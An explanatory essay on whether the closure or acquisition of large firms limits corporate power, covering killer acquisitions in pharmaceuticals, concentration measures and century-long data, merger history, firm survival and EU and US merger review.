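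The startup's project is worth 30 to its owners because it would earn 50 and still needs 20 of spending. If the company buys the project, it earns 95 after costs by finishing it or 100 by shelving it. Without the purchase it would earn 60, so it can pay up to 40 for the project and shelve it. Both sides gain at any price between 30 and 40, but patients never get the new medicine.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, built a fuller model of this choice and tested it on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Drug development suits this test because researchers can follow a project from one owner to the next. Cunningham and colleagues counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. They compared how overlapping and other projects fared before and after the acquisition.

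In an average year, a project had a 19.9% chance of showing some sign of development, such as a new trial. The estimated chance was 17.5% if the buyer had no competing drug and 13.4% if it had one. Overlapping projects were therefore 23.4% less likely to make progress than other acquired projects. Before the acquisitions, the two groups had developed at about the same rate.

The drop was concentrated where the buyer had the most to lose, in markets with few competing drugs and when the buyer's own patents were far from expiring. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which American companies had to notify the competition authorities.

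Cunningham and colleagues tested several more innocent explanations:

- Buyers might keep only the best of a target's projects, but the result also held for targets that had only one.
- Buyers might pick up failing projects cheaply, but overlapping projects were not in decline beforehand and did not sell for less.
- Buyers might want the technology, but their later drugs were not chemically closer to the acquired ones.
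- Buyers might want the scientists, but only 22% of the targets' inventors ever worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to stop a competing drug project. The estimate is indirect because companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug. Only 14% of the projects were reported as terminated, so the researchers had to treat inactivity as a sign that a project had ended. They also note that the overall effect on society is uncertain, since the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start more drug projects.

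The American company Questcor is an example, although it bought only the rights to a drug and not the company behind it. Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions that had no competitor in the United States. In 2013 it bought the American development rights to Synacthen, a synthetic alternative, and did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Questcor of protecting a monopoly, and its owner, Mallinckrodt, agreed in 2017 to pay $100 million to settle the case.

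A later study for the European Commission by Buccirossi and colleagues supports the suspicion but doesn't give a firm count. They started with 6,315 drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018, including licenses and research agreements as well as acquisitions. They could establish what 3,193 of these covered, and 240 brought together competing projects. After 89 of the 240 deals, or 37%, one of the projects stopped without a clear technical or safety reason.

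That 37% is not the share of deals made to end a competitor, because companies abandon most drug projects whoever owns them, often without saying why. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that public information is usually not enough to establish the motive. Even if all 89 deals were made to end a competitor, they would be less than 3% of the deals with known contents. The American and European results are consistent with such purchases being a real but minor part of the market. Much less is known about other industries, where projects are usually harder to follow and a buyer may merge two similar product lines simply to save money.

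### NatWest, a quarter of a century later

When RBS bought NatWest for about £21 billion in 2000, it kept the NatWest name, much of the branch network, and the private bank, Coutts. It sold NatWest's fund manager, Gartmore, and within three years it had moved NatWest's accounts to its own computer systems.

NatWest, RBS and Ulster Bank, which had belonged to NatWest, still had separate names and branches in 2012, but they depended on the same computer systems and the same staff to run them. After a faulty software update that June, customers of all three banks could not use their accounts properly, some of them for weeks. The failure affected at least 6.5 million people in Britain, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which later fined the banks.

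In 2020 the parent company changed its name from Royal Bank of Scotland Group to NatWest Group, because most of its customers already used the NatWest brand. National Westminster Bank still exists as a legal company, and Coutts still serves wealthy clients. But the group has its headquarters in Edinburgh, where RBS was based, and NatWest never regained its own management. The new name is misleading, because it was RBS that took over NatWest.

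An acquisition is therefore a fairly good sign that somebody is still using the company's property. In Harford and colleagues' sample, 69% of sites were still open after three years, including those the buyer had sold on, as were about four-fifths of the plants in the older manufacturing sample. An acquisition is a weaker sign that the same people still work together, and on its own it is almost no evidence of whether they still work in the same way. In most acquisitions of large companies, the buyer gets working assets and a chance to learn what the company's people know, but it has to do so before they leave.

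## Do acquisitions concentrate an economy more than closures do?

An acquisition concentrates a market more than a closure does if the buyer is one of the larger firms in that market, and less if the buyer is small. Across the US economy, large companies' share of business assets has risen a great deal over the past century, but researchers have not established how much of that rise came from acquisitions rather than from companies growing on their own.

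### Who gets the customers

Concentration is the share of a market, or of all business assets, that the largest firms hold. For a single market, economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent. The index is 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly and 100 for a market with a hundred equal firms.

Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The smallest firm then exits in one of five ways:

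| What happens to the smallest firm | New shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| It closes and a newcomer takes all its customers | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The third-largest firm buys it | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 |
| It closes and its rivals gain in proportion to their size | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | 3,580 |
| The second-largest firm buys it | 40, 40, 20 | 3,600 |
| The leader buys it | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |

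Concentration depends more on who takes over the market share than on whether the firm was bought or closed. An acquisition raises the index by 2ab, where a and b are the percentage shares of the buyer and the target. If the target closes instead and its rivals absorb its share in proportion to their own, the index changes from H to (H − b²)/(1 − b/100)². In this market, an acquisition raises the index more than a closure does if the buyer's share is above about 29%.

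For a very small target, the break-even share is H/100, or 30% here. That is also the firms' average market share, counting each firm once for every customer it has.

These figures hold only if the buyer keeps all the target's customers. If the leader kept only half of them and the rest went to the other two firms in proportion to their size, the index would be 3,598, almost the same as after a closure.

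The effect of a purchase also depends on what would have happened without it. If the smallest firm was healthy, its purchase by the leader raises the index by 800. If it was about to close anyway, the purchase raises the index by only 220 more than the closure would have. The takeover counts from North America and Britain can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

### From one market to the whole economy

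When a steelmaker buys a food company, the index stays the same in both markets, but one management now controls more of the economy. The index is also impractical for a whole economy because calculating it requires the size of every firm. Researchers therefore usually measure the largest companies' share of all business assets or sales.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 companies, and the top 1%, or ten companies, own 90% of all company assets. The tenth-largest company owns 3% and the eleventh owns 2%. If the largest company buys the tenth, the eleventh moves up into the top ten, whose share rises to 92%. If the tenth closes and many small companies buy its assets, the eleventh also moves up, but the top ten's share falls to 89%.

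But if nobody can use the assets and they are scrapped, the top ten owns 890 out of a smaller total of 970, or 91.8%, which is nearly the same share as after the takeover. A closure spreads assets more widely only if smaller companies can use them.

### A century of American companies

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tables that the American tax authority has published since 1918. They group all corporations by size, including private companies that stock-market data would miss. Between 1931 and 2018, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

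Sales became more concentrated too. The top 1% of corporations by sales made 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. That gain came mostly from mid-sized companies, since the smaller half of corporations had never had much of the total.

The timing differed between industries, as the average asset share of the top 1% in each decade shows:

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
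| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| All sectors | 72% | 85% | 97% |

The top 1% of US corporations grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. The top 0.1% in 2010 was roughly as many companies as the top 1% in 1930, and it held nearly 90% of corporate assets, compared with 70% for the 1930 group. That increase is still large, but smaller than either of the headline figures.

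Kwon and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring the top 1% as a share of the top 10%, which should not depend much on how many tiny companies exist. That share also rose. But these results cover far more than a handful of giants, and studies that follow only the twenty or so largest companies have tended to find weaker trends.

The whole economy can also become more concentrated without leaving customers fewer companies to choose from. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, the town's market becomes less concentrated while the chain's share of the economy grows. Kwon and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about market power. Profits as a share of sales showed no trend over the century.

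*Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found similar increases in ten market economies. In the countries with sales data, the share of sales going to the top 1% of firms typically rose from around 50% in the 1950s to around 80% by the 2010s. Their share of employment changed much less, and in France it fell from about 65% around 1970 to about 55% in 2020, according to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*.

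This may be because large firms expanded by automating instead of hiring. Employment did become almost as concentrated as sales in retail and wholesale trade, where Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann suggest there has been less scope for automation. If a firm's power comes from its capital and revenue, large firms have gained a good deal of it, but they direct about the same share of the workforce as before.

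### Why large companies gained ground

An earlier version of the American study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), attributed the rise mainly to growing economies of scale, where producing more lowers the cost of each unit. Suppose an old method costs 10 to set up and 5 per unit, while a new one costs 110 to set up and 3 per unit. The new method is cheaper only for a firm that makes more than 50 units. Large firms adopt it and grow further, while small firms keep the old method and stay small.

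Their evidence was that concentration rose in the same industries, and at about the same times, as spending on research and information technology. Concentration in restaurants, for example, began to rise around the 1960s, when the large chains appeared. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to grow faster, which would be surprising if large firms had mainly been restricting output to raise prices.

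Large companies might report such spending more completely than small ones, so Kwon and colleagues also compared concentration with the number of breakthrough patents in an industry. They found the same pattern.

Other explanations fit the timing less well. Concentration rose whether or not the US government enforced competition law strictly, and changes in concentration were not significantly related to the number of cases the Department of Justice brought. International trade grew quickly only from about 1970, after much of the rise in manufacturing concentration had happened.

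In their summary of the version published in 2024, Kwon and colleagues wrote that causes are hard to establish but that persistent economic forces seem important. The increases in other countries support this view, since those countries did not all change their laws in the same way at the same time.

Economies of scale can explain why being large became more profitable, but a company can grow large either by building new plants or by buying its rivals. Mergers could therefore have produced much of the rise in concentration even if economies of scale were the underlying reason for it.

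### How much came from mergers?

Kwon and colleagues chose not to analyze mergers. Good long-run data on them are scarce, and economies of scale or changes in the law can themselves cause mergers. They also cited research that found no strong trend in the value of mergers relative to the American economy between 1968 and 1999.

That last point does not show that mergers were unimportant. If companies buy 2% of the economy's assets from smaller companies every year, concentration keeps rising unless something offsets it, even though merger activity has no trend. A better reason for caution is that many deals are between companies that are already large. Kwon and colleagues noted that in many of the big mergers of the conglomerate boom, when companies bought businesses in unrelated industries, a company in the top 0.1% apparently bought another in the top 1%. Such a deal hardly changes the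 share of the top 1%. The same caution applies to the American acquisitions that Eckbo and Lithell counted.

The clearest case of mergers concentrating an economy is the American merger wave around 1900, which the historian Naomi Lamoreaux described in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* (1985). More than 1,800 firms disappeared into combinations with their competitors. Of the 93 combinations whose market shares Lamoreaux could trace, 42 controlled at least 70% of their industry when they formed.

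Many did not keep such large shares. U.S. Steel, formed by merging several steel companies, made about two-thirds of American steel in 1901 but less than half by the mid-1920s, as its competitors grew faster. A merger raises concentration at once, but the effect can fade if the merged company is no more efficient than its rivals.

The wave also came too early to explain most of the later rise. According to historical sources that Kwon and colleagues collected, the hundred largest manufacturers held about 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909, after the wave had ended, and more than 50% by the 1970s. Merger waves in the 1920s and 1960s may have contributed, but nobody has reliably separated their effect from that of internal growth.

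In *Concentration in Modern Industry* (1977), Leslie Hannah and John Kay argued that mergers were the main cause of rising concentration in Britain after 1919. To separate the effect of mergers from that of internal growth, they took the firms that merged during a period and added them together at the sizes they had at its start. They counted the resulting increase in concentration as the effect of mergers and attributed the rest of the change to internal growth. By this measure, mergers accounted for essentially the whole increase from 1957 to 1969.

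Their critics thought this gave mergers too much weight. The economist Peter Hart and a colleague estimated that mergers caused closer to half of the rise in concentration in a similar period. S. J. Prais, in *The Evolution of Giant Firms in Britain* (1976), emphasized that concentration can rise through chance alone.

Suppose four firms each have 25% of a market, which gives an index of 2,500. In the first year, two of them double in size, and the index rises to 2,778. In the second year, one of the larger firms and one of the smaller firms double, so the firms' sizes are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1. The index is now 3,086, although no firm has merged or had any lasting advantage.

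Chance probably can't explain the whole American pattern, though. Kwon and colleagues pointed out that concentration rose at different times in manufacturing and in services, which random growth does not easily explain.

Hannah and Kay's method also doesn't account for what would have happened to the merged firms without the mergers. In the four-firm example, it attributes an increase of 800 to the leader's purchase even if the target would have closed anyway. If many of the British targets were in decline, the method overstates the effect of mergers on concentration. It understates that effect if the purchases helped buyers grow faster afterwards, because it counts that growth as internal.

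*Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (Faccio and McConnell, 2020) found that companies that had spent more on acquisitions of at least $25 million since 1980 were significantly more likely to be among the twenty largest in their country in 2018. But successful companies have more money to spend on acquisitions, so some of them would probably have stayed large without buying anyone. Faccio and McConnell also found that a company's size in 1980 still predicted its size in 2018 after they accounted for this spending.

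Mergers clearly concentrated many American industries around 1900 and probably caused a large part of the increase in concentration in Britain after the Second World War. For the American economy since the 1930s, the evidence that scale mattered is stronger than the evidence that any particular way of becoming large did.

### Companies that split up

Companies also break apart. In a spin-off, a company gives its shareholders shares in one of its divisions, which becomes an independent company. General Electric, once the most valuable company in the world, spun off its healthcare business in 2023 and its energy business in 2024. The remaining company makes aircraft engines.

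If a firm with 40% of a market splits into two competitors with 25% and 15%, the index falls by 750. General Electric's divisions sold different products, so its split did not lower the index in any market, but it did reduce the assets under a single management.

When a company sells a division, another company usually buys it. Kaplan and Weisbach found that acquirers often sell businesses they once bought, but a sale to a larger company adds to concentration. An investment fund may also buy the division and later sell it to a competitor.

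Governments have sometimes forced companies to split up, and some of the pieces later merged again. The American telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a competition case, which created seven regional companies. One of them, later called SBC, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. The following year, the new AT&T bought BellSouth, another of the seven.

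The break-up of pyramidal business groups is less familiar, but it may have been the largest break-up of corporate power in American history. In a pyramid, a company at the top controls other listed companies, which control further ones below them. A family that owns 51% of the first company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls all three but has only about 13% of the third company's value. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) found more than 50 large groups of this kind in the United States in the 1930s, which included about half of the largest American manufacturers.

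By 1950 the groups were largely gone. A 1935 law broke up those that ran electricity, gas and other utilities, mostly after courts began enforcing it in 1940. Congress also began to tax dividends whenever one company paid them to another. If the tax took 10% at every level, a dividend passing through three levels would lose 27%. A parent company could avoid the tax by owning more than 85% of its subsidiary, but then it could no longer control a large company with a small investment. Kandel and colleagues think several reforms worked together with a political climate hostile to big business, but they can't measure the effect of each one.

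The tax data behind the American concentration figures probably miss much of this change. Before 1954, a parent and its subsidiary could count as one company only if the parent owned at least 95% of the subsidiary, and from 1934 to 1941 most corporations could not file together at all. So the companies in a pyramid would usually have appeared as separate corporations, even if one family controlled them all. Control of American business in the 1930s was more concentrated than the 70% figure suggests, so the concentration of control may have risen less since then than the concentration of assets in single corporations.

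Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose under each set of filing rules, so rule changes do not explain the whole trend. Their figures also include the effects of every spin-off, break-up and new company, so mergers and the internal growth of large companies concentrated assets more than those changes dispersed them.

### The giants of 1910

A concentrated economy could still have a different set of large companies in every generation. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected this, because new firms with better products would keep replacing old ones. Faccio and McConnell tested the idea on 1,115 companies, each among the twenty largest in one of 60 present-day countries around 1910. They ranked the companies by book equity, the value of a company's assets in its accounts minus its debts.

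By 2018, 152 of them, or 13.6%, were still among the twenty largest in their country. Another 399 still operated but had dropped out of the top twenty, and 184 had been dissolved. Faccio and McConnell could not find out what had happened to the other 380. Excluding countries that came under communist rule, where governments abolished most private companies, 16.2% were still in the top twenty.

These figures don't show how many companies stayed independent. Faccio and McConnell followed the combined company after a merger, and the buyer after an acquisition if the buyer's website or Wikipedia page mentioned the target. Some of the 152 therefore survive only as part of an acquirer, like many of the Fortune companies of 1955.

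Size and political connections predicted which of the twenty largest companies would stay in the top twenty. A company one standard deviation larger than another was 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to still be there a century later. In the 19 countries with data on political connections, companies with a director or senior officer who was also a member of the government or parliament were 11.5 points more likely to stay, where the average chance was 10%. Sharing directors with other large companies made no clear difference over the century, and neither did working in a new technology.

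Faccio and McConnell found no sign among 793 Italian companies in 1911 that politically connected companies stayed large because they were better run. The connected companies were no more profitable than the others. Connections also helped less in countries open to both foreign trade and foreign capital, which suggests that politicians had protected these companies from competition. The test of openness is rough, however. For lack of better data, one version used the number of telephones per person in 1914 to estimate a country's demand for capital.

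Most of the companies that replaced the giants were not new. In the 29 countries with data from 1980, about 18% of the largest companies of 2018 were founded after 1980. About 24% had already been in the top twenty in 1980, and the remaining 58% were older companies that had grown. In another draft, Faccio and McConnell cite earlier research showing that economies tend to grow more slowly when their large companies are seldom replaced.

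Fiat, the Italian carmaker, was one of the companies to grow into the top group. Founded in 1899, it was only the 48th-largest company in Italy in 1911. One of its founders, Giovanni Agnelli, became a senator in 1923, and in 1930 the government raised the tariff on imported cars from 60% to more than 100%. High tariffs and quotas still protected Fiat after the Second World War, and several of Agnelli's grandchildren sat in parliament. Fiat was among Italy's twenty largest companies in 1980, 2000 and 2018. In 2021 it merged with the French maker of Peugeot and Citroën to form Stellantis.

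## Is the death of firms a check on power?

The death of large firms is a weak check on power because most of them pass their business to another owner when they end. A firm's customers and staff often disperse more during its gradual decline than at its legal end. Governments can block some of the takeovers that would concentrate power most, but merger law mainly protects competition and barely addresses political influence.

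### From trees to giant sequoias

In 1890, the English economist Alfred Marshall compared firms to trees in a forest. Many businesses then still depended on their founders, and his *Principles of Economics* described how success in such a business leads to more success. Profits bring credit, and credit pays for specialized machines and staff. These lower the firm's costs, so it can cut prices and win more customers. Marshall wrote that if an able owner could keep this up for a hundred years, that owner and one or two others would divide the whole industry between them.

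Age prevents permanent dominance. The tallest trees get the most light, but they eventually weaken and make room for younger ones. Private businesses were similarly limited by a human lifetime, because the founder grew old and successors usually had less energy or talent.

A joint-stock company, which belongs to its shareholders, can keep replacing its managers. Hannah notes that by the sixth edition, in 1910, Marshall had revised his comparison of firms to trees, conceding that large joint-stock companies "often stagnate, but do not readily die". Hannah studied the giant firms of 1912 to find out whether they were like ordinary trees or like giant sequoias, which live for centuries. The typical giant had lost more than half of its relative size, so the old comparison still had some truth in it.

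Marshall also saw a weaker check on the power of large companies. A company that outlives its founder may hold a prominent place in its industry permanently, but it has probably lost so much flexibility that smaller and younger rivals have some advantages over it. On this view, large companies lose power by becoming slow, even if they never close.

Joseph Schumpeter put more weight on what happens outside the firm. *Creative Destruction* (Schumpeter, 1950) argues that the competition that matters comes from new products, new technologies and new kinds of organization, which threaten the existence of established firms as well as their profits. For example, a group of small shops that avoid competing on price has little to fear from one more small shop, but a department store or a supermarket can put them all out of business.

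In these examples, the newcomer is often larger than the firms it displaces. Schumpeter counted U.S. Steel among the new forms of organization. He was mainly interested in whether output grows and prices fall over several decades, and by that standard, replacing one giant with a more efficient one is a success. For someone worried about concentrated power, the replacement only changes which company holds it.

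Schumpeter defended some practices that keep rivals out, because a company may not risk a large investment without that protection. He concluded that there was no general case for breaking up big companies, but accepted that some restrictions do lasting harm and that governments could have good reasons to regulate.

### Does a short life mean a weak firm?

People who ask whether large organizations are already superintelligent have disagreed about what the death of firms shows. Some see it as a sign of weakness. The cities of New Orleans and Hiroshima survived Hurricane Katrina and an atomic bomb, respectively, while the airline Pan Am and the energy company Enron are gone. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West also found, in data on more than 23,000 listed companies, that profit per employee falls as companies grow. On this view, corporations that were very good at pursuing their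 goals would last longer and wouldn't become less efficient as they grew.

The other side replies that lifespan is a poor measure of an organization's abilities, because a dead company's parts can be sold and its expertise can outlast it, while a person's skills die with the person. The skeptics answer that a long life is useful in itself, because an old company has had time to build a reputation and can wait decades for an investment to pay off.

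The evidence suggests that acquisitions preserve a firm's property better than its expertise. Most of an acquired firm's sites are still open three years later, but its staff leave unusually fast and the buyer often replaces its routines. An organization can therefore lose much of what made it capable while its assets make the buyer more powerful.

Corporations also have limits unrelated to how long they last. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Large organizations do well at work they can divide into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone.

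### The argument in steps

The claim that mortality keeps corporate power in check needs three premises:

1. Large firms end.
2. When a large firm ends, what it controlled is dispersed.
3. This happens soon enough to matter.

Large firms do end, although slightly more than half of the giant firms Hannah studied were still independent after 83 years. The claim that a firm's power disperses when it ends is the weakest part of the argument, because so many firms end by being acquired. How soon firms must end for this to check their power depends on how quickly they gain it.

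Suppose a firm grows at a steady rate *g* and has a constant risk λ of disappearing each year. It needs (ln *k*)/*g* years to become *k* times as large, and its chance of lasting that long is *k*^(−λ/*g*). If half of all firms disappear within ten years, λ is about 0.069. A firm that grows at 5% a year then has a 4% chance of becoming ten times as large before it disappears.

That calculation assumes that every exit ends the firm's power. In the North American data, bankruptcy and liquidation made up only about 14% of the exits with a clear cause. If only those exits dispersed anything, λ would fall to about 0.0097, and a business would have a much better chance of growing tenfold under one owner or another:

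| Growth per year | Chance of growing tenfold if any exit disperses the business | Chance if only bankruptcy and liquidation do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 64% |
| 20% | 45% | 89% |

The real chances at each growth rate probably lie between the two columns, because acquirers close or sell part of what they buy and many bankruptcies keep the business together. Few firms can sustain 20% growth for long, but one that does has a good chance of becoming very large even if every exit counts as a death.

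### Markets and employees

A firm has power over a market if it can raise prices or shut out rivals without losing too many customers. Closing or selling the firm does not reliably reduce that power, because a larger rival may end up with its customers.

Firms often lose market power while they are still operating. U.S. Steel lost its dominance without going bankrupt or being acquired, but the decline took more than twenty years. Schumpeter advised judging the system over decades, which doesn't help customers who need to buy steel in the meantime.

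An employer's power over its workers depends on how easily they can find other work. A firm that closes loses its power over its workers, but its closure can strengthen the remaining employers. Suppose a town has a factory, a hospital and a warehouse. If the factory closes, its workers apply for jobs at the other two, which then have less reason to offer good wages. If the warehouse's owner buys the factory and keeps it open, the jobs survive, but the town still has one fewer employer.

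In Kim's study of startups, high earners were especially likely to leave after an acquisition, so a takeover disperses people whose skills are in demand. It does much less to disperse workers with few other options, over whom employers have the most power.

### Politics

A company's political power comes from its money, its contacts and the jobs it provides in politicians' districts. A buyer acquires the plants and can keep the lobbyists, but personal contacts are harder to transfer because a minister who was close to the old chief executive owes nothing to the new one. If the company closes, its lobbying stops, though other companies in the industry may want the same laws.

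Political power also makes a firm less likely to die. Faccio and McConnell found that large firms with political connections were more likely than other large firms to stay at the top for a century, and the German government stepped in when Holzmann was in trouble. The death of firms is therefore least reliable as a check on those with the most political influence.

A law that a company lobbied for can outlive the company. In 2000, the US Congress exempted much electronic energy trading from federal oversight, a change that Enron had lobbied for and that critics called the "Enron loophole". Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 and never returned to business. Congress did not close most of the loophole until 2008, and Enron's competitors used it in the meantime.

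### Information

Companies gain power from their records about people, and those records survive a company's end better than most of what it has. The genetic-testing company 23andMe held data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That summer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought nearly all of the business, including the data, for $305 million. Customers could ask the company to delete their records, but the records of everyone who didn't ask passed to the new owner.

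Power also depends on what outsiders know about a company, and an acquisition can reduce what they know. A listed company has to publish regular accounts, but after a takeover its results are usually combined with the buyer's.

*How M&A Delistings Affect the Quality of Information About Peer Firms*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research by Anna Bergman Brown, Donal Byard and two colleagues on 815 American companies that left the stock market through mergers and acquisitions. They examined financial analysts' forecasts for other companies in the same industries, from six quarters before each delisting to six quarters after it. The sample covers more than 200,000 company quarters.

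After the delistings, analysts' forecasts of the other companies' earnings became less accurate and differed more from one another. The effect lasted up to six quarters, the longest period the researchers examined. It was larger when the acquired company had probably contributed more to what analysts knew about the industry.

A merger can also change how companies compete, which might make their profits harder to predict. But Brown and her colleagues found two reasons to think the missing accounts mattered more. Forecasts did not get worse after mergers that companies announced but never completed. And among analysts who covered the same remaining company, only those who had also followed the target made larger errors after the merger.

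The study measures earnings forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence of what regulators, employees or voters might no longer know. A company that closes also stops publishing accounts, but no business remains to watch. After an acquisition, the business may be as active as before, with much less public information about it.

### What death still does

An acquisition ends the acquired firm's separate management and that management's plans. This matters if the danger is what one particular company intends to do. Credit Suisse's executives could not keep a strategy that UBS opposed, and some drug projects stopped after a competitor bought them.

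But an acquisition can also give a company with harmful plans more resources. Suppose ten firms of equal size have different plans, one of which is dangerous. The firm with that plan starts with a tenth of all the resources. If the firms buy one another until only one is left, and each is equally likely to be the last, there is a 90% chance that the dangerous plan disappears and a 10% chance that all the resources go towards it. On average its share is still a tenth, but if it survives, the acquisitions have removed the nine other managements that might have resisted it.

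Buyers also close part of what they buy or sell it to other owners, and some of the dismissed staff presumably take their skills to other firms. This does disperse some power, but the buyer chooses what to give up and has a strong incentive to keep the parts that add most to its own power.

A better defense is that the fear of being overtaken restrains companies while they are alive. Schumpeter wrote that competition from new products "disciplines before it attacks", and thought that even a company with no visible rivals would often behave much as if it had some. One of his examples was the Aluminum Company of America, a monopoly that kept innovating to keep its position, according to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*. Customers benefited from the innovation, but the company stayed a monopoly. The threat limited how it used its market power without reducing its size.

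A threatened company may buy its challenger instead of improving its own products. Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 and later asked a court to make Meta sell both. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta held a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors.

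Schumpeter's supporters can point out that TikTok emerged as a challenger even though Meta had bought two others. But that took years, and TikTok's owner was already a large Chinese company that could pay for its growth. A small startup with the same product might have accepted an offer from Meta.

### Review before the merger

If large firms usually die by being acquired, the main legal check is the power to decide who may buy whom. Governments prefer to use it before a deal closes, because companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff and computer systems. The FTC, however, sued Meta over its purchase of Instagram eight years after the deal.

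In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies must report most deals above a threshold, $133.9 million in 2026, and usually wait 30 days before completing them. The wait is 15 days for a sale in bankruptcy, where delay could destroy the business. The FTC or the Department of Justice can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they need a court order to stop a deal that the companies insist on completing.

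The European Commission reviews mergers between companies whose sales exceed certain thresholds. It can prohibit a deal without going to court if it concludes that the deal would more likely than not significantly impede effective competition. The companies can then appeal to the EU's courts.

When a government blocks a sale, the owner often finds another buyer. In October 2022, an American judge stopped Penguin Random House, the country's largest book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster for about $2.2 billion. The Department of Justice had argued that the merger would reduce competition for books by top-selling authors and so lower their advances. A year later, the investment firm KKR bought Simon & Schuster for $1.62 billion. Simon & Schuster still changed owners, but the ruling prevented its largest competitor from controlling it.

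Governments can also approve a merger on the condition that the companies sell part of their business to a competitor. In 2020, T-Mobile bought Sprint, the smallest of the four national mobile networks in the United States. The Department of Justice required the companies to sell Sprint's prepaid phone business to the satellite-television company Dish, which was supposed to build a new fourth network. Several states still thought the merger would harm customers and sued to stop it. The judge ruled against them, partly because Sprint seemed unlikely to remain a strong competitor on its own.

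Dish replaced Sprint only briefly. In 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX, and Dish's phone service came to depend largely on AT&T's network. A forced sale disperses power only if the buyer can run the business successfully, and a government has to judge that in advance.

### The exception for failing firms

Both American and European law make an exception when the target would otherwise close, because a takeover by a competitor may then leave customers no worse off. The American conditions come from Supreme Court decisions, and the European ones come from guidelines that the Commission published in 2004, which still apply to mergers notified in 2026.

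| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the firm | It faces a grave probability of failure | Financial difficulties would soon force it out of the market |
| Other ways to survive | It has no realistic prospect of reorganizing in bankruptcy | Its assets would inevitably leave the market without the merger |
| Other buyers | No other buyer is available | No other purchase would harm competition less |

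These conditions are hard to meet. Two-thirds of the large bankrupt companies that Gilson and colleagues studied reorganized successfully, so even a bankrupt company may not qualify in the United States. The required search for other buyers matters most for dispersing power, because it prevents a dominant competitor from taking over a failing firm just by making the highest offer if a smaller company would also keep the business going.

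The Supreme Court applied the exception strictly in 1969, in a case about the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. The papers had combined their business operations in 1940 and stopped competing for readers and advertisers. One of them was losing money at the time, but its owners were not about to close it and had not tried to sell it to anyone else, so the Court rejected the papers' defense. Publishers used their political power to weaken this legal check on their market power. They lobbied for a change in the law, and in 1970 Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which allowed such arrangements.

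The European Commission applied the exception to the Greek airlines Aegean and Olympic Air only on their second attempt to combine. It blocked their merger in January 2011 because together they controlled more than 90% of the domestic market. It approved Aegean's purchase of Olympic in October 2013. By then the Greek economic crisis had sharply reduced demand for flights, and the Commission concluded that Olympic would soon have to close and that no other credible buyer existed. The market became nearly as concentrated as the Commission had tried to prevent, but by 2013 blocking the deal would probably not have kept a second airline in business.

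Many troubled companies are between healthy and failing. The consulting firm AlixPartners asked for more guidance on three such situations in its response, *The European Commission's consultation on draft new Merger Guidelines* (2026). A healthy company may have a failing division, an owner may want to leave a market for strategic reasons, or competition may be weakening in general. Companies in these situations have a reason to understate their prospects, because regulators may then treat a merger as less harmful.

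### How much of a firm's power merger law covers

On 7 December 2026, the European Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. They explain when the Commission may consider growth through mergers good for competition and how it will weigh a merger's benefits. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they also include the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer shuts down a rival's project. An "innovation shield" is meant to reassure startups and investors whose deals pose no such problem.

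Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft published that spring, shows how the European Commission's concerns had spread beyond prices. The draft covered mergers that reduce workers' mobility or wages, give a company sensitive data about its competitors, or help entrench a dominant company's position. The Commission had already blocked a deal on that last ground in 2023, when Booking, a dominant hotel-booking site, tried to buy the flight-booking company eTraveli. Booking appealed, and the court had not yet ruled in May 2026.

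Cleary Gottlieb expected the draft to make EU merger control neither stricter nor more lenient overall. The Commission had long been able to approve a harmful merger if its benefits outweighed the harm, but it had never done so. ERT (2026), which lobbies for large European companies, objected that companies were asked to quantify a merger's benefits when the Commission did not have to quantify the harm.

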